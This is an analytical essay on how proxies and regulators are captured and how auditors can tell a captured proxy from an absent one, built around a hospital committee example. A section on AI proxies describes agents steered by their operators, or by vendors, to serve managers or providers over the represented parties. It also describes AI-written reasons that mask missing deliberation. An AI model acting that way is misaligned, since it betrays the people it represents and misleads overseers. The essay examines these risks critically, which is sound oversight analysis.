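Theories of capture began with government agencies that regulate an industry. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. He used the example of weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served more and so competed with the trains. Across the 48 states, limits were looser where farms had many trucks, and where trucks threatened the railways less because most rail freight travelled long distances.

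Stigler inferred the purpose of a rule from who gained by it. But almost every rule benefits somebody, so finding a beneficiary doesn't prove that the rule was meant to benefit them. A writer in ProMarket also objects that Stigler's phrase "as a rule" claims too much.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a higher standard for showing capture. They define it as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interest, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who claims capture must therefore say what the public interest is, in terms that evidence could prove wrong, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. They must also show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change and that its efforts explain a good part of it.

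In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to try to abolish the commission that regulated the railways. Olney thought the commission would satisfy the public while supervising very little, and would come to share the railways' views as it aged. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer predicted. They accept that their standard for diagnosing capture may miss some real cases, but think that false diagnoses are far more common.

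The requirement of intent is better suited to accusing an industry than to judging a proxy. A member who votes to please the managers is captured even if the managers have never thought about her. The managers' intent affects who deserves the blame, and whether the hospital should discipline them or redesign the seat.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than if the regulation were abolished or replaced. A member who gives way on the yearly check but stops other harmful changes is probably worth keeping. If she approves whatever the managers want, she may be worse than no member at all, because her approval makes their proposals look safe.

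### Choosing an agreeable spokesman

Managers can capture a proxy's office without corrupting anyone if they can choose a proxy who already agrees with them. Suppose three of ten honest candidates for the seat think the yearly check is a waste of time. If the managers pick one of the three, she'll sincerely vote as they wish, without any pressure or reward.

In *Speaking for Others*, Salkin (2024) argues that people become informal representatives when an audience treats them as speaking for a group, whether or not the group has agreed. An audience can do this by inviting someone to a meeting in the group's place or by relying on them to explain what the group wants.

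In 1895 the Black educator Booker T. Washington told an audience of Black and white southerners in Atlanta that agitating for social equality was "the extremest folly", and promised white southerners patient help from Black people. Salkin lists the organisers of the event, Governor Rufus Bullock and President Theodore Roosevelt among those who treated Washington as a spokesman for Black Americans. W. E. B. Du Bois also treated him as one, though he criticised Washington's concessions. Washington may have believed what he said, but an audience can get a convenient spokesman without bribing anyone if it favours whoever asks for least.

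A chosen spokesman can also keep others from being heard. The singer Bono campaigned on poverty and AIDS in Africa. Salkin cites the journalist George Monbiot, who argued that world leaders saw Bono as the representative of the poor and so did not invite the poor to speak. At the hospital, managers who have a member representing future patients may feel less need to hear from former patients.

The party that benefits may be part of the represented group. The Southern Christian Leadership Conference, a civil rights organisation, spoke for Black southerners in general. The historian Barbara Ransby criticised its founders for concentrating on voting and equal treatment in public places when many poor sharecroppers could barely afford a bus fare. Similarly, a member nominated by a heart charity might favour future heart patients over everyone else who will need a bed.

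Salkin uses "capture" for cases where a group treats someone as its representative without having authorised them, and equates this with elite capture, in which a privileged few take over something meant for everyone. Authorisation is a useful test for groups that can give it, but future patients can't, so even a representative who served them faithfully would fail it.

### Money and careers

Once a proxy is in office, other people can reward her for being lenient. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) lists several ways firms can influence the officials who regulate them. Bribes are possible but uncommon. More often, officials hope for a later job with the firm or its lawyers. Firms can also befriend officials, refrain from criticising the agency in public, or support politicians with influence over it.

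A firm may sway a regulator more effectively with the prospect of a future job than with a bribe. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains that when a firm hires former regulators, it publicly shows current ones that it rewards leniency, which a secret payment can't do. In the paper's model, a total ban on such jobs is usually less efficient than a rule that depends on what the regulator reported.

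The single six-year term rules out renewal as a reward, but the managers could still offer the member paid consulting work in her seventh year. The hospital could forbid this, but might then lose good candidates who expect to go on working in local healthcare. It could instead have the appointing panel review her record and refuse permission if she had kept quiet about a serious harm.

### A supervisor who can hide what it knows

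Laffont and Tirole's model explains when it is worth paying a regulator to stay silent. A monopoly firm knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run, but Congress, which pays its costs, doesn't. If the technology is cheap, the firm can make more money by letting Congress believe it's expensive.

Congress relies on an agency to investigate a firm's true costs. The agency sometimes finds proof of them and sometimes finds nothing. It can't forge proof, but it can hide what it has found and say that the search failed, so the firm may offer to pay for the agency's silence.

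Hidden payments cost a firm more than they are worth to the agency. Both parties risk prosecution, and officials would prefer cash to benefits such as expensive dinners and may feel guilty about helping a firm. In the model, a benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $(1 + k), where k is the extra cost of making the transfer. A firm that gains T from the agency's silence can therefore offer it a benefit worth at most T/(1 + k).

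A simplified condition adds the possibility that somebody finds out. The proxy does better by reporting harm when

R + pP ≥ T/(1 + k).

R is the reward for reporting, which can include a good reputation and the satisfaction of doing the job properly. The chance that someone discovers the concealment is p, and P is the penalty if they do. The left side is what the proxy expects to lose by keeping quiet, and the right side is the most the capturing party can offer.

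Suppose dropping the yearly check is worth 100 to the managers and k is 0.25. They can offer the member at most 100 ÷ 1.25 = 80. If the reward for reporting is 20, the expected penalty must be at least 60 to match that offer. With a penalty of 200, p must be at least 60 ÷ 200 = 0.3.

| Case | Most the managers can offer | Lowest p that makes reporting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 80 | 0.30 |
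| No reward for reporting (R = 0) | 80 | 0.40 |
| Half the penalty (P = 100) | 80 | 0.60 |
| Costlier hidden transfers (k = 1) | 50 | 0.15 |
| Half the gain from silence (T = 50) | 40 | 0.10 |
| Twice the gain from silence (T = 200) | 160 | 0.70 |

If the managers gained more than 275 from silence, they could offer more than 220, and reporting wouldn't be worthwhile even if discovery were certain. A large penalty also does little if discovery is unlikely, and p may be close to zero when nobody compares the rankings with what later happens to patients.

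The numbers are invented, and nobody could measure a member's conscience on this scale. A person whom no offer would tempt has a very high R. When the condition fails, capture is possible but not certain, because the managers may be too honest to make an offer. The condition is more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting what a particular member will do.

Hospitals could easily overlook the remedy of reducing what managers gain from the member's silence. Laffont and Tirole find that the best response to possible collusion is to lower the stakes of the groups that might collude. For example, the hospital could require managers to spend any hours saved by dropping a safeguard on other safety work. The managers would then have less reason to want the member's silence, and nobody would need to watch her more closely.

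The model also explains why future patients are at such a disadvantage. In the model, a group that can't organise has an infinite cost of transferring money, so it can't offer an official anything. According to Laffont and Tirole, interest groups have more power when they want the supervisor to hide information than when they want it revealed. Opposing groups don't necessarily offset each other, either. If the managers want silence about the yearly check and the supplier wants silence about faults in the system, the committee may know less about both.

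### Borrowed information and a shared outlook

A member who accepts no favours still has to learn about the ranking system from the people who run it. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes what the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture, in which interest groups overwhelm regulators with complicated material. The managers could send the member 2,000 pages and still follow the rule that she receive documents three weeks before a vote. Without the independent statistician, she might have to rely on the managers' summary.

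Kwak writes about how regulators come to see the world as the industry they regulate does. He suggests that people are more readily persuaded by those they regard as members of their own group, those with higher status, and those they know socially. In one experiment, Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than other officers, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another, people offered more money to players whom the researchers had called "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the researchers had picked the stars more or less by chance.

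These experiments show that small social differences can affect behaviour, but not how much they affect decisions about banks or hospitals. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit by staff from a new consumer protection bureau to a large financial company. A company executive mistook a man there for one of the bureau's staff. "No, I'm one of you," the man replied, but he worked for the company's existing regulator.

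The member for future patients will spend years in meetings with the managers and perhaps one afternoon a year with former patients. She may start to see the yearly check as the managers do, as "our workload problem". Penalties can't prevent this, because she believes she is doing her job. Regular contact with former patients and their families might help more.

A shared outlook is also very hard to tell apart from reasonable disagreement. Kwak gives the example of a US banking regulator whose ruling freed banks from state limits on credit card late fees. This helped the banks, but the regulator could plausibly argue that simpler rules would make credit cheaper for everyone. Even a disastrous result wouldn't show which explanation was right, since a sensible decision can turn out badly. Kwak concludes that in most cases nobody can prove that cultural influence determined what a regulator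 did.

### Guardians with something to gain

Some of the clearest evidence of proxies who serve themselves comes from guardianship in the United States. In *Guardianships* (2010), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found hundreds of allegations of abuse, neglect or financial exploitation by guardians between 1990 and 2010, from 45 states and the District of Columbia. In 20 closed cases the office examined, guardians had stolen or improperly obtained a total of $5.4 million from 158 people. Courts had failed to screen the guardians adequately in six of these cases and to supervise them properly in 12.

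These figures show that such abuse happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often. The investigators selected the 20 cases, and some allegations may be false or concern the same guardian. The true number could be much higher, because many victims can't complain. When the office studied the subject again in 2016, it still couldn't estimate how common abuse was, because states didn't have reliable figures on how many guardians there were or how many people were under their care.

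A guardian who never steals from a patient may still have a conflict of interest, such as serving the hospital. In 2019 the comptroller of Orange County, Florida, reported that the hospital group AdventHealth had paid one professional guardian nearly $4 million over about ten years for services to its patients, and that the guardian had not disclosed the payments to the court.

These payments gave the guardian a strong reason to please the hospital, but they don't show which decisions, if any, would have been different without the money. Even a guardian with a serious conflict of interest may be right that a patient is well enough to leave. To find out whether the money mattered, investigators would need to compare the guardian's discharge and treatment decisions with those of guardians who had similar patients but weren't paid by the hospital.

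Relatives can have conflicts of interest too. A daughter may inherit more if her father dies before nursing-home fees consume his savings, or she may depend on his pension and want doctors to keep him alive. No one has a good count of how often such interests change a decision, partly because relatives may not know whether their own interests influenced them.

### Who controls an AI proxy

The people who run an AI agent for future patients can influence what it says without offering it anything.

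The managers can start with the agent's instructions. If they tell it to "balance the needs of present and future patients", the instruction will sound fair, but future patients will no longer have an advocate of their own.

Whoever chooses an agent's training data and documents can limit which harms it detects. An agent that relies only on the hospital's reports will miss harms to patients whom the hospital never followed up. It might then accurately report that it has found no evidence of harm.

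A company may supply the agent, and it will want the hospital to renew the contract. Renewal is a legal payment that nobody has to hide, so k is close to zero. If the other numbers in the original example stay the same, the managers' best offer rises from 80 to 100, and the minimum p rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The penalty also has to fall on the company, since fining a language model would achieve nothing. Some surrogates already fear that hospitals would use preference predictors to cut costs.

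The managers may also be able to replace the model. They could test five models on old proposals, keep the one that produces the fewest objections, and describe the change as an upgrade. The choice could matter a great deal, because the outputs of the models that Jang and colleagues tested differed widely. The independent panel that appoints the human member could prevent this by also choosing the model, approving its instructions and publishing any changes.

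#### A duty of loyalty

Consumers face a similar problem with AI agents that shop or book travel for them. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) warn that the companies behind these agents may steer the agents against users' interests. Their example is Amazon, whose shopping agent can buy products from competing websites. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs its own products against the alternatives, or whether advertising affects its recommendations. This gives Amazon an opportunity to favour itself, but doesn't show that it has done so.

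Genasci Smith and colleagues think disclosure wouldn't be enough, because users may never see the options that an agent rejected. They propose a legal duty of loyalty for developers and for the companies that deploy agents, starting with fields such as healthcare and finance. These companies would have to disclose their commercial ties, avoid steering users to their own products against the users' interests, and get users' consent before using personal data for other purposes or taking certain high-stakes actions. The duty would fall on companies because software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages.

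US law doesn't yet impose this duty. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would prohibit agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment. The bill was still a discussion draft in August.

A duty to the user could help the stroke patient's sister if she asked an agent to argue with the hospital for her. It would do much less for future patients, because the hospital would be the user of their agent, and an agent loyal to its user would serve the managers. The law would have to make the company owe its duty to the represented party, much as a trustee can owe duties to unborn grandchildren.

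#### When everyone has a loyal agent

Even if every person had a perfectly loyal AI agent, institutions could still gain power over them. Hospitals, companies and governments would have agents too, and could afford stronger models and more computing time. A patient who argues with a hospital today is arguing with people, and may sometimes outthink them. If her cheap agent had to negotiate with the hospital's expensive one, she would probably lose more often.

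Institutions may also coordinate more easily than individuals. A hospital's agents can share information and work towards one goal, whereas the agents of a thousand patients would serve people who want different things. Each patient might accept a reasonable private settlement, and then nobody would insist that the hospital fix its ranking system.

There is little direct evidence about how agents of unequal strength bargain, though the differences in influence that Anthis and colleagues found between models give the argument some support. But the hospital already has lawyers and statisticians and the sister has neither, so even a cheap agent might help her more than a better one helps the hospital. Personal agents therefore seem worth having, but patients would still need public institutions that limit what a hospital can do with its advantages.

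### Insiders and outsiders

A proxy's interest in the decision is a reason to check for capture, but not enough to reject the proxy. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days earlier, which gives the police good reason to investigate the son but not enough evidence to convict him. The stroke patient's sister may gain from the patient's death and still choose what the patient would have wanted.

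A proxy with no ties to the hospital may also know too little to be useful. A nurse who has worked in the intensive care unit for twenty years knows which records staff fill in carelessly and which warnings they ignore. Suppose the managers make 20 harmful proposals. The nurse recognises the harm in 16 but keeps quiet about four to protect her friendships, so she objects to 12. An outsider who recognises the harm in only eight objects to fewer proposals than the nurse, even if he objects to all eight.

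The nurse objected to more of the harmful proposals, but the hospital also needs to know which four she let through. If they were minor, she is clearly the better choice. But if she kept quiet whenever the managers cared most, those four proposals might do more harm than the other 16 together.

Salkin accepts that experts can know things that the people they represent don't, and that relying on this knowledge needn't be disrespectful. But she thinks outsiders should normally defer to a group whose oppressors justified their treatment of it by claiming that it couldn't govern itself, unless the group has authorised the outsiders and they are actively talking with its members. People with intellectual disabilities have often heard this claim, so a doctor who speaks for them should consult those who can express a view. The nurse can't consult future patients, but the hospital could pair her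 with an outsider who has access to the same data and doesn't need the managers' friendship.

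## Why a record of decisions may not reveal a captured proxy

An auditor can study the objections of a nurse who opposes 12 harmful proposals out of 20, but when a member never objects, the record shows only a list of proposals that passed. Suppose an auditor visits the hospital after five years and finds that the committee approved all 100 proposed changes to the ranking system, with no objection on behalf of future patients. The log could be identical whether the member representing those patients was serving the managers or had stopped coming after the first month.

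### What silence cannot settle

Statisticians compare two explanations with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the other is true. A ratio of 10 favours the first explanation, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. For the hospital's log,

P(no objections | captured) ÷ P(no objections | absent) = 1 ÷ 1 = 1.

If the managers want every proposal to pass, neither a captured proxy nor an absent one will ever object, so a log of decisions without objections can't show which kind of proxy was involved. An auditor who thought capture three times as likely as absence before opening the log should still think so after reading it, however many silent decisions it records.

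For this result to hold, the log must contain only proposals, objections and outcomes, and the capturing party must want every proposal in it to pass. The committee must also receive the same proposals, and treat them the same way, whether the proxy is captured or absent. These assumptions are plausible at a hospital where the managers write most of the proposals, but any of them can fail.

Many observers of American government in the 1970s concluded from this sort of evidence that regulatory agencies had escaped congressional control. Congress seldom held hearings about the agencies and approved their budgets with little thought. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, replied that hearings would be just as rare if Congress had firm control, since an agency that fears a hearing will try not to provoke one. Weingast (1984), in *The congressional-bureaucratic system*, went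 further and called much of the earlier evidence "not evidence at all", which is correct for any fact that both theories predict equally well.

To choose between the theories, Weingast and Moran needed evidence that would differ depending on which was right. They found that between 1964 and 1976 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, brought a larger share of its cases under a law on honest lending when the senators overseeing it supported consumer protection more strongly. An independent agency would have had less reason to follow those senators, although the agency and the senators could both have been following public opinion.

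Congress held angry hearings about the commission in 1979, after less sympathetic senators had replaced most of those overseeing it. Weingast and Moran concluded that the new senators were reversing their predecessors' policy, not reining in an agency that had long ignored Congress. Similarly, if the member at the hospital objects for the first time after years of silence, it might be because the managers have changed, not because the member has become braver.

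### A hundred proposals without an objection

A proxy's silence is still evidence that she is not faithful. Suppose 5% of proposals harm future patients and a faithful proxy notices 60% of those. She will object to 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% of all proposals, so the probability that she stays silent on any one of them is 0.97. If the proposals are independent, the probability that she stays silent on 100 of them in a row is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%.

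Suppose also that the auditor initially sees a 50% chance that the member is faithful, a 25% chance that she is captured and a 25% chance that she is absent. To apply Bayes' rule, the auditor multiplies each of these by the probability of silence if that case were true, then divides each result by the sum of the three results.

| | Before reading the log | Probability of silence | Product | After reading the log |
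|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 50% | 0.048 | 0.024 | 4.5% |
| Captured | 25% | 1 | 0.250 | 47.7% |
| Absent | 25% | 1 | 0.250 | 47.7% |

The auditor can now be fairly confident that something is wrong, but has learned nothing about whether the member is captured or absent. After the member has stayed silent on 200 proposals, the chance that they are faithful falls to 0.2%, and the chances of capture and absence rise to 49.9% each.

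The hospital needs to know whether the member is absent or captured, because the remedies differ. It can fix an absence by finding somebody who will attend and do the work. But if the managers control the member by offering her a future job, they can make her replacement the same offer.

The 4.5% depends heavily on how often a faithful member would notice harm. If she would notice only 10% of harmful proposals, she would stay silent through 100 proposals about 61% of the time, and the auditor should still give a silent member a 38% chance of being faithful. A faithful member's mistakes may also come in groups. If she doesn't understand rare conditions, she might miss every harmful proposal that involves them, which would make a long silence more likely than the calculation assumes.

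### Proposals that nobody makes

The calculation also assumes that the managers would propose the same things whoever held the seat. If they expect a faithful member to delay a harmful change and demand written reasons, they may drop it before it reaches the committee. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) discusses this effect as the "rule of anticipated reactions", a term from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. In the paper's example, a president sends Congress only the bills that most members will like. Congress passes them all, but this doesn't show that the president has power over Congress.

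Suppose a faithful member's presence cuts the share of harmful proposals from 5% to 0.5%. She would then object to only 0.3% of proposals, and the probability that she stays silent through 100 of them would be 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 74%. After reading the same log, the auditor should assign a probability of 42.5% to her being faithful and 28.7% each to capture and absence. If the auditor thinks her presence is equally likely to have this effect or no effect, the probability that she is faithful should be about 28%.

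You can't tell from the log which assumption is right, because it doesn't contain the proposals that the managers abandoned. Farzulla likewise warns that a veto for people with high stakes may change which proposals others make, so comparing decisions before and after the veto as if the proposals had stayed the same can be misleading.

#### A court that almost never refuses

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may conduct intelligence surveillance, and it normally hears only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 it denied 11 of 33,900 requests, and critics called it a rubber stamp.

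According to Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, the court's approval rate alone doesn't show that it is a rubber stamp. Requests take time to prepare, and government lawyers who have filed thousands of them know what the judges will accept. The judges also indicate how they are likely to rule before the government submits its final application, so the lawyers can improve a weak request or withdraw it. The presiding judge reported that over three months in 2013, 24.4% of matters involved substantive changes after the court had raised questions. A count of outcomes would include every changed request that passed as an ordinary approval. James Boasberg, another judge who served on the court, gave a similar figure of about 20%, according to Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*.

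Clarke also points out that American courts approved 99.93% of the 50,419 ordinary wiretap requests that police and prosecutors made between 1968 and 2012. A very high approval rate may therefore be normal where judges hear only one side. But Clarke accepts that those judges might be rubber stamps too, in which case the comparison wouldn't show that the surveillance court reviews requests properly.

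The figures for changed requests are better evidence, though they come from judges defending their own court. In some of these cases, the government may only have supplied more information and then got everything it wanted. The figures show that the court did work that wouldn't appear in a count of refusals, but not that it did enough. Similarly, the member for future patients could have won changes to drafts without the hospital's log recording them.

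#### When the proxy does the anticipating

A proxy can also stay silent because she expects to lose. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz noted that sociologists consistently found power in local communities to be highly centralised, while political scientists found it widely spread. In a later paper, they complained that many researchers looked for power only where people made decisions. They described another way to use power, "nondecision-making", which limits decisions to safe issues by shaping a community's values and procedures.

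Bachrach and Baratz take an example from a study of a small town, described under the pseudonym Springdale. The town's school administrators had serious grievances. But rural values dominated the town, most of its leaders were not professionals, and by tradition it settled every issue by unanimous vote, so the administrators decided it was wiser to say nothing. Anyone who read only the town's decisions would have found no sign of a dispute.

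At the hospital, the member might want the system tested on patients with rare conditions but expect the managers to reject the idea. If she gives up without proposing it, she isn't necessarily serving the managers, but she has stopped doing what a faithful proxy does. The auditor will see the same empty column that a captured proxy would leave.

Some critics objected that nobody can observe a decision that never happened. Bachrach and Baratz answered that researchers can still observe the hidden grievance and the pressures that keep it hidden. Debnam, in *Nondecisions and Power*, disagreed, arguing that the idea requires nothing that an ordinary study of decisions couldn't provide. Debnam seems right about the hospital, because the member's choice to stay silent is itself a decision. Bachrach and Baratz admit the same was true of the school administrators. The log doesn't record the member's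 choice, but the auditor could ask her about it.

Harmful changes may also bypass the committee. The managers could assign nobody to the yearly check instead of proposing to drop it. The log would then contain fewer harmful proposals, just as it would if a strong member had deterred them, but future patients would be no safer. Before crediting the member with deterrence, the auditor should find out whether the hospital still does the check.

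### Counting silence as consent

As with the vote on the yearly check, measured consent to any decision depends on how the auditor codes people who said nothing. If staff and present patients hold 70% of the stakes in a change and all consent, while future patients hold the other 30%, measured consent can be anywhere from 70% to 100%.

Whether this matters depends on how much consent the hospital requires.

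| Consent required | Silence counted as refusal | Silence counted as consent |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of stakes | Enough | Enough |
| Three-quarters of stakes | Not enough | Enough |
| All stakes | Not enough | Enough |

The two-thirds result depends on the 30% figure, which is only an estimate. If the true stake of future patients could be anywhere from 20% to 50%, the lower bound could be anywhere from 80% to 50%, and the decision might not meet even a two-thirds requirement. Farzulla therefore recommends repeating the calculation for every plausible set of stakes and reporting when the answer changes. If a rule requires everyone's consent, no one can confirm that the decision met it while even one affected person's answer is unknown.

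Survey researchers sometimes fill in missing answers by assuming that people who didn't reply resemble those who did. Farzulla warns that this assumption isn't automatically credible when the reason an answer is missing may be connected with the person's stake. At the hospital, future patients can't answer because they will arrive later, which is also why they will suffer the harm and today's staff won't.

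A captured proxy makes it more tempting to record consent that future patients never gave. If their seat is empty, the committee's secretary can only record "unknown" for their 30% of the stakes. If a captured member fills the seat and votes yes, the secretary may count those patients as consenting and report 100% consent. Since a proxy can't consent on their behalf, this would be what Farzulla calls a "scope failure", the use of a real authorisation for a purpose it doesn't cover.

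### When the log can separate capture from absence

A slightly fuller log may be enough to distinguish a captured member from an empty chair. If the secretary records votes by name, the log will show 100 votes in favour for a captured member who attends and none for an empty chair. But many committees only ask whether anyone objects, so there are no named votes to record. An attendance list would help in those cases, though it wouldn't reveal a member who attended every meeting without reading the papers.

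The hospital's rules can also make a vacant seat visible in the log. If the committee can't weaken long-term safeguards while the seat is vacant, proposals to do so should appear as postponed. If all 100 proposals passed, including some that weakened safeguards, that would be evidence that somebody held the seat, but it wouldn't show whether that person did anything.

#### Votes and reasons

Votes and attendance can't show why a member agreed. Bachrach and Baratz describe an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. The man stops, but he may be a trained soldier who would obey any sentry, armed or not. In that case the gun had no effect, although an onlooker would think it did. Similarly, a member who votes with the managers may have found their argument convincing, in which case she would have voted the same way even if they had nothing to offer her.

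Written reasons give the auditor more evidence. A captured member has to explain why dropping the yearly check is acceptable, and a statistician can compare her explanation with the forecast. But an honest member who misunderstood the forecast might give the same poor reason, and a clever captured member might give a good reason that wasn't her own.

Reasons are also becoming easier to fake. Learning for Sustainability's *AI can produce the record of participation without the participation* (2026), an essay by the facilitator Will Allen, argues that organisations can now generate a convincing account of a consultation even when much of the consultation is missing. For example, a list of themes can't show whether people worked through a disagreement or somebody smoothed it over. The essay offers no measurements, but the same thing could happen at the hospital. A member who had stopped reading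 the proposals could have an AI system write a thoughtful page about each one. The auditor would then find 100 sets of reasons for proposals the proxy hadn't read.

#### Token objections and useful vetoes

A captured member who knows that auditors count objections can make a few that don't hinder the managers, such as complaints about the wording of a notice. Suppose she objects to 3% of proposals, the same rate as a faithful member. An auditor who finds three objections in the log can then rule out an absent proxy, but can't use the number of objections to tell a captured member from a faithful one. Starting from the same chances of 50% faithful, 25% captured and 25% absent, the auditor would end with 67% faithful and 33% captured. A hospital that judged its proxy by the number of objections would encourage these token objections. The auditor needs to know what each objection was about and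 whether it hindered anything the managers cared about.

The managers may also want the member to block a proposal, which an absent proxy couldn't do for them. Suppose the doctors propose an expensive independent test of the rankings. The managers don't want to pay for it or be seen opposing it, so they have the member argue that future patients would gain more from new equipment.

If the managers wanted to block 2% of proposals in this way, a captured member would stay silent through 100 proposals with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Complete silence would then be much stronger evidence of absence than of capture. With the original assumptions about a faithful member, the auditor would assign a probability of about 8% to the member being faithful, 11% to captured and 81% to absent.

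The likelihood ratio is therefore closest to 1 where the capturing party controls the agenda, since that party has no reason to block its own proposals. On a committee where doctors, managers and patients all make proposals, a proxy captured by the managers will eventually have to side with them against someone, and the auditor can check whose proposals she opposes.

### Summaries that leave out dissent

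An auditor who reads a summary instead of the full minutes may miss a faithful proxy's objection. Governments and companies increasingly use AI to write such summaries. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) examined how well two official summaries represented the participants in Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy.

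More than 11,000 Canadians answered questions on eight topics. The government used several language models to sort the answers. People checked the results at several stages, and the government drew on this work in its final report. Mahajan compared the 2,496 usable English responses about education and skills, and the 2,757 about safety and public trust, with the government's six-sentence summary of each topic.

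The comparison used embeddings, which turn text into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each participant's coverage score was the similarity between their response and the closest sentence in the summary. Mahajan then replaced the summary with the responses of six randomly chosen participants and recalculated the scores, repeating this 2,000 times. The official summaries scored 9.1% lower than the random responses on education and 8.0% lower on trust.

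This comparison is somewhat unfair to the government because six real responses are written like other responses, while an official summary uses general phrases that may cover many views without closely resembling any of them. Mahajan acknowledges that random quotations wouldn't make a coherent policy document, and treats the comparison as a diagnostic.

Mahajan classified participants as excluded if their scores were more than one standard deviation below the average, which applied to 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust. These totals mean little by themselves, because about 16% of any bell-shaped set of scores falls that far below its average. Who was excluded is more revealing. Mahajan had grouped the responses by subject.

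| Topic | Group of responses | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Workforce skills | 0.0% |
| Education | Scepticism about AI in education | 0.7% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 40.3% |
| Education | Criticism of educational technology | 78.6% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 0.0% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI | 33.0% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 50.2% |
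| Trust | Distrust of technology and oversight | 88.1% |

Most of the groups that criticised AI were poorly covered, but there were exceptions to the pattern. The summary covered sceptics about AI in education almost as well as people who wrote about workforce skills. Half of those who wanted transparency and regulation counted as excluded, although that is a fairly mainstream view. The summary on trust also included a sentence about strong scepticism, so it didn't remove dissent entirely.

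Style probably explains part of the result. Short responses scored lower, and responses with a confident, demanding tone scored higher. Of the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, 154 counted as excluded on both, when about 54 would be expected if the two results were unrelated. Some people may therefore write in a way that summaries tend to miss, whatever the topic.

Mahajan also found that only 13% of participants' key phrases on education, and 18% on trust, appeared in the summaries, and considers this inconsistent with good-faith compression. That seems too strong, because participants used more than 2,000 phrases on each topic and any six-sentence summary would leave most of them out.

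Mahajan accepts that a low score also doesn't prove exclusion. If someone writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession and the summary mentions "concerns about job displacement", the score may be mediocre even though the summary includes the concern. The study also can't show whether the AI or the officials left out the missing views, because it had no comparable summary written without AI. But the differences between groups are large, and the same groups were at a disadvantage when the scores were calculated with two other embedding models. A hospital that lets AI summarise its minutes should expect that the summary may leave out some objections.

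Missing objections would weaken the auditor's conclusions. If a summary left out 80% of a faithful member's objections, the auditor would see her object to only 0.6% of proposals on average, and she would appear silent through 100 of them about 55% of the time. After such a silence, the chance that she is faithful would be 35%, not 4.5%. An auditor who didn't know about the missing objections would wrongly conclude that she had almost certainly failed future patients.

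### A filled seat can hide the gap

A captured proxy and an empty seat may look the same in the log, but they can affect everyone else differently. If a patients' charity knows the seat is empty, it may start reading the committee's proposals itself. Suppose 5 of the 100 proposals are harmful and the charity would stop 2 of them. If a captured member holds the seat, the charity may leave the work to her, and all 5 will pass.

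A captured member isn't always worse than an absent one, since a member who gave way only on the yearly check might stop three other harmful proposals. An absent member can also leave outsiders just as unaware of the problem as a captured one if the hospital's website still lists her name and nobody knows she has stopped attending. Patients lose most when a proxy does little and outsiders believe she is doing the job.

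An English court case shows how this can happen to one patient. *AJ v a Local Authority* (2015), a note by the London barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, describes an elderly woman with dementia, known as AJ, who lived in an annexe of her niece's house. In June 2013 the niece and her husband, Mr C, took AJ to a care home just before they went on holiday. They said they could no longer look after her, and everyone involved hoped she would stay there permanently. AJ repeatedly asked to leave.

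The law entitled AJ to a representative who would help her challenge her detention in court. The local authority appointed Mr C, although he supported keeping her in care and had pointed out his conflict of interest. It also appointed an independent advocate, but the two men communicated poorly, and neither brought a challenge for months. When they spoke in November, the advocate realised that Mr C wasn't going to act. The case reached court in December.

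A log of AJ's case up to that point would have shown that she had a representative and an advocate, and that neither had challenged her detention. A reader could easily have concluded that two people had considered it and found nothing wrong. If both posts had been empty, the authority could hardly have missed that she had nobody to act for her.

Calling Mr C captured may be too strong. He had an interest in AJ staying in care, but he also believed it was best for her, and he may have been right. AJ's lawyers eventually stopped pursuing her return home because her condition had worsened and no agency would provide care there. But she had a right to a prompt hearing whatever her chance of winning, and her representative's job was to help her get that hearing.

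Mr Justice Baker ruled that the authority should not have appointed Mr C, and that appointing an advocate as well didn't correct the mistake. Even with both posts filled, the authority still had to monitor whether Mr C was actually representing AJ, replace him if he wasn't, and consider going to court itself if both men failed to act. At the hospital, the panel that appoints the member for future patients could take on a similar duty, checking both that somebody holds the seat and what she does when a proposal threatens those patients.

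## Tests that separate faithful, captured and absent proxies

The panel that appoints the member for future patients could plant a harmful proposal among the real ones and see whether she objects. If she does, the panel knows she reads the papers. If she doesn't, the panel can't tell whether she is captured or absent, because the proposal would pass unopposed in either case.

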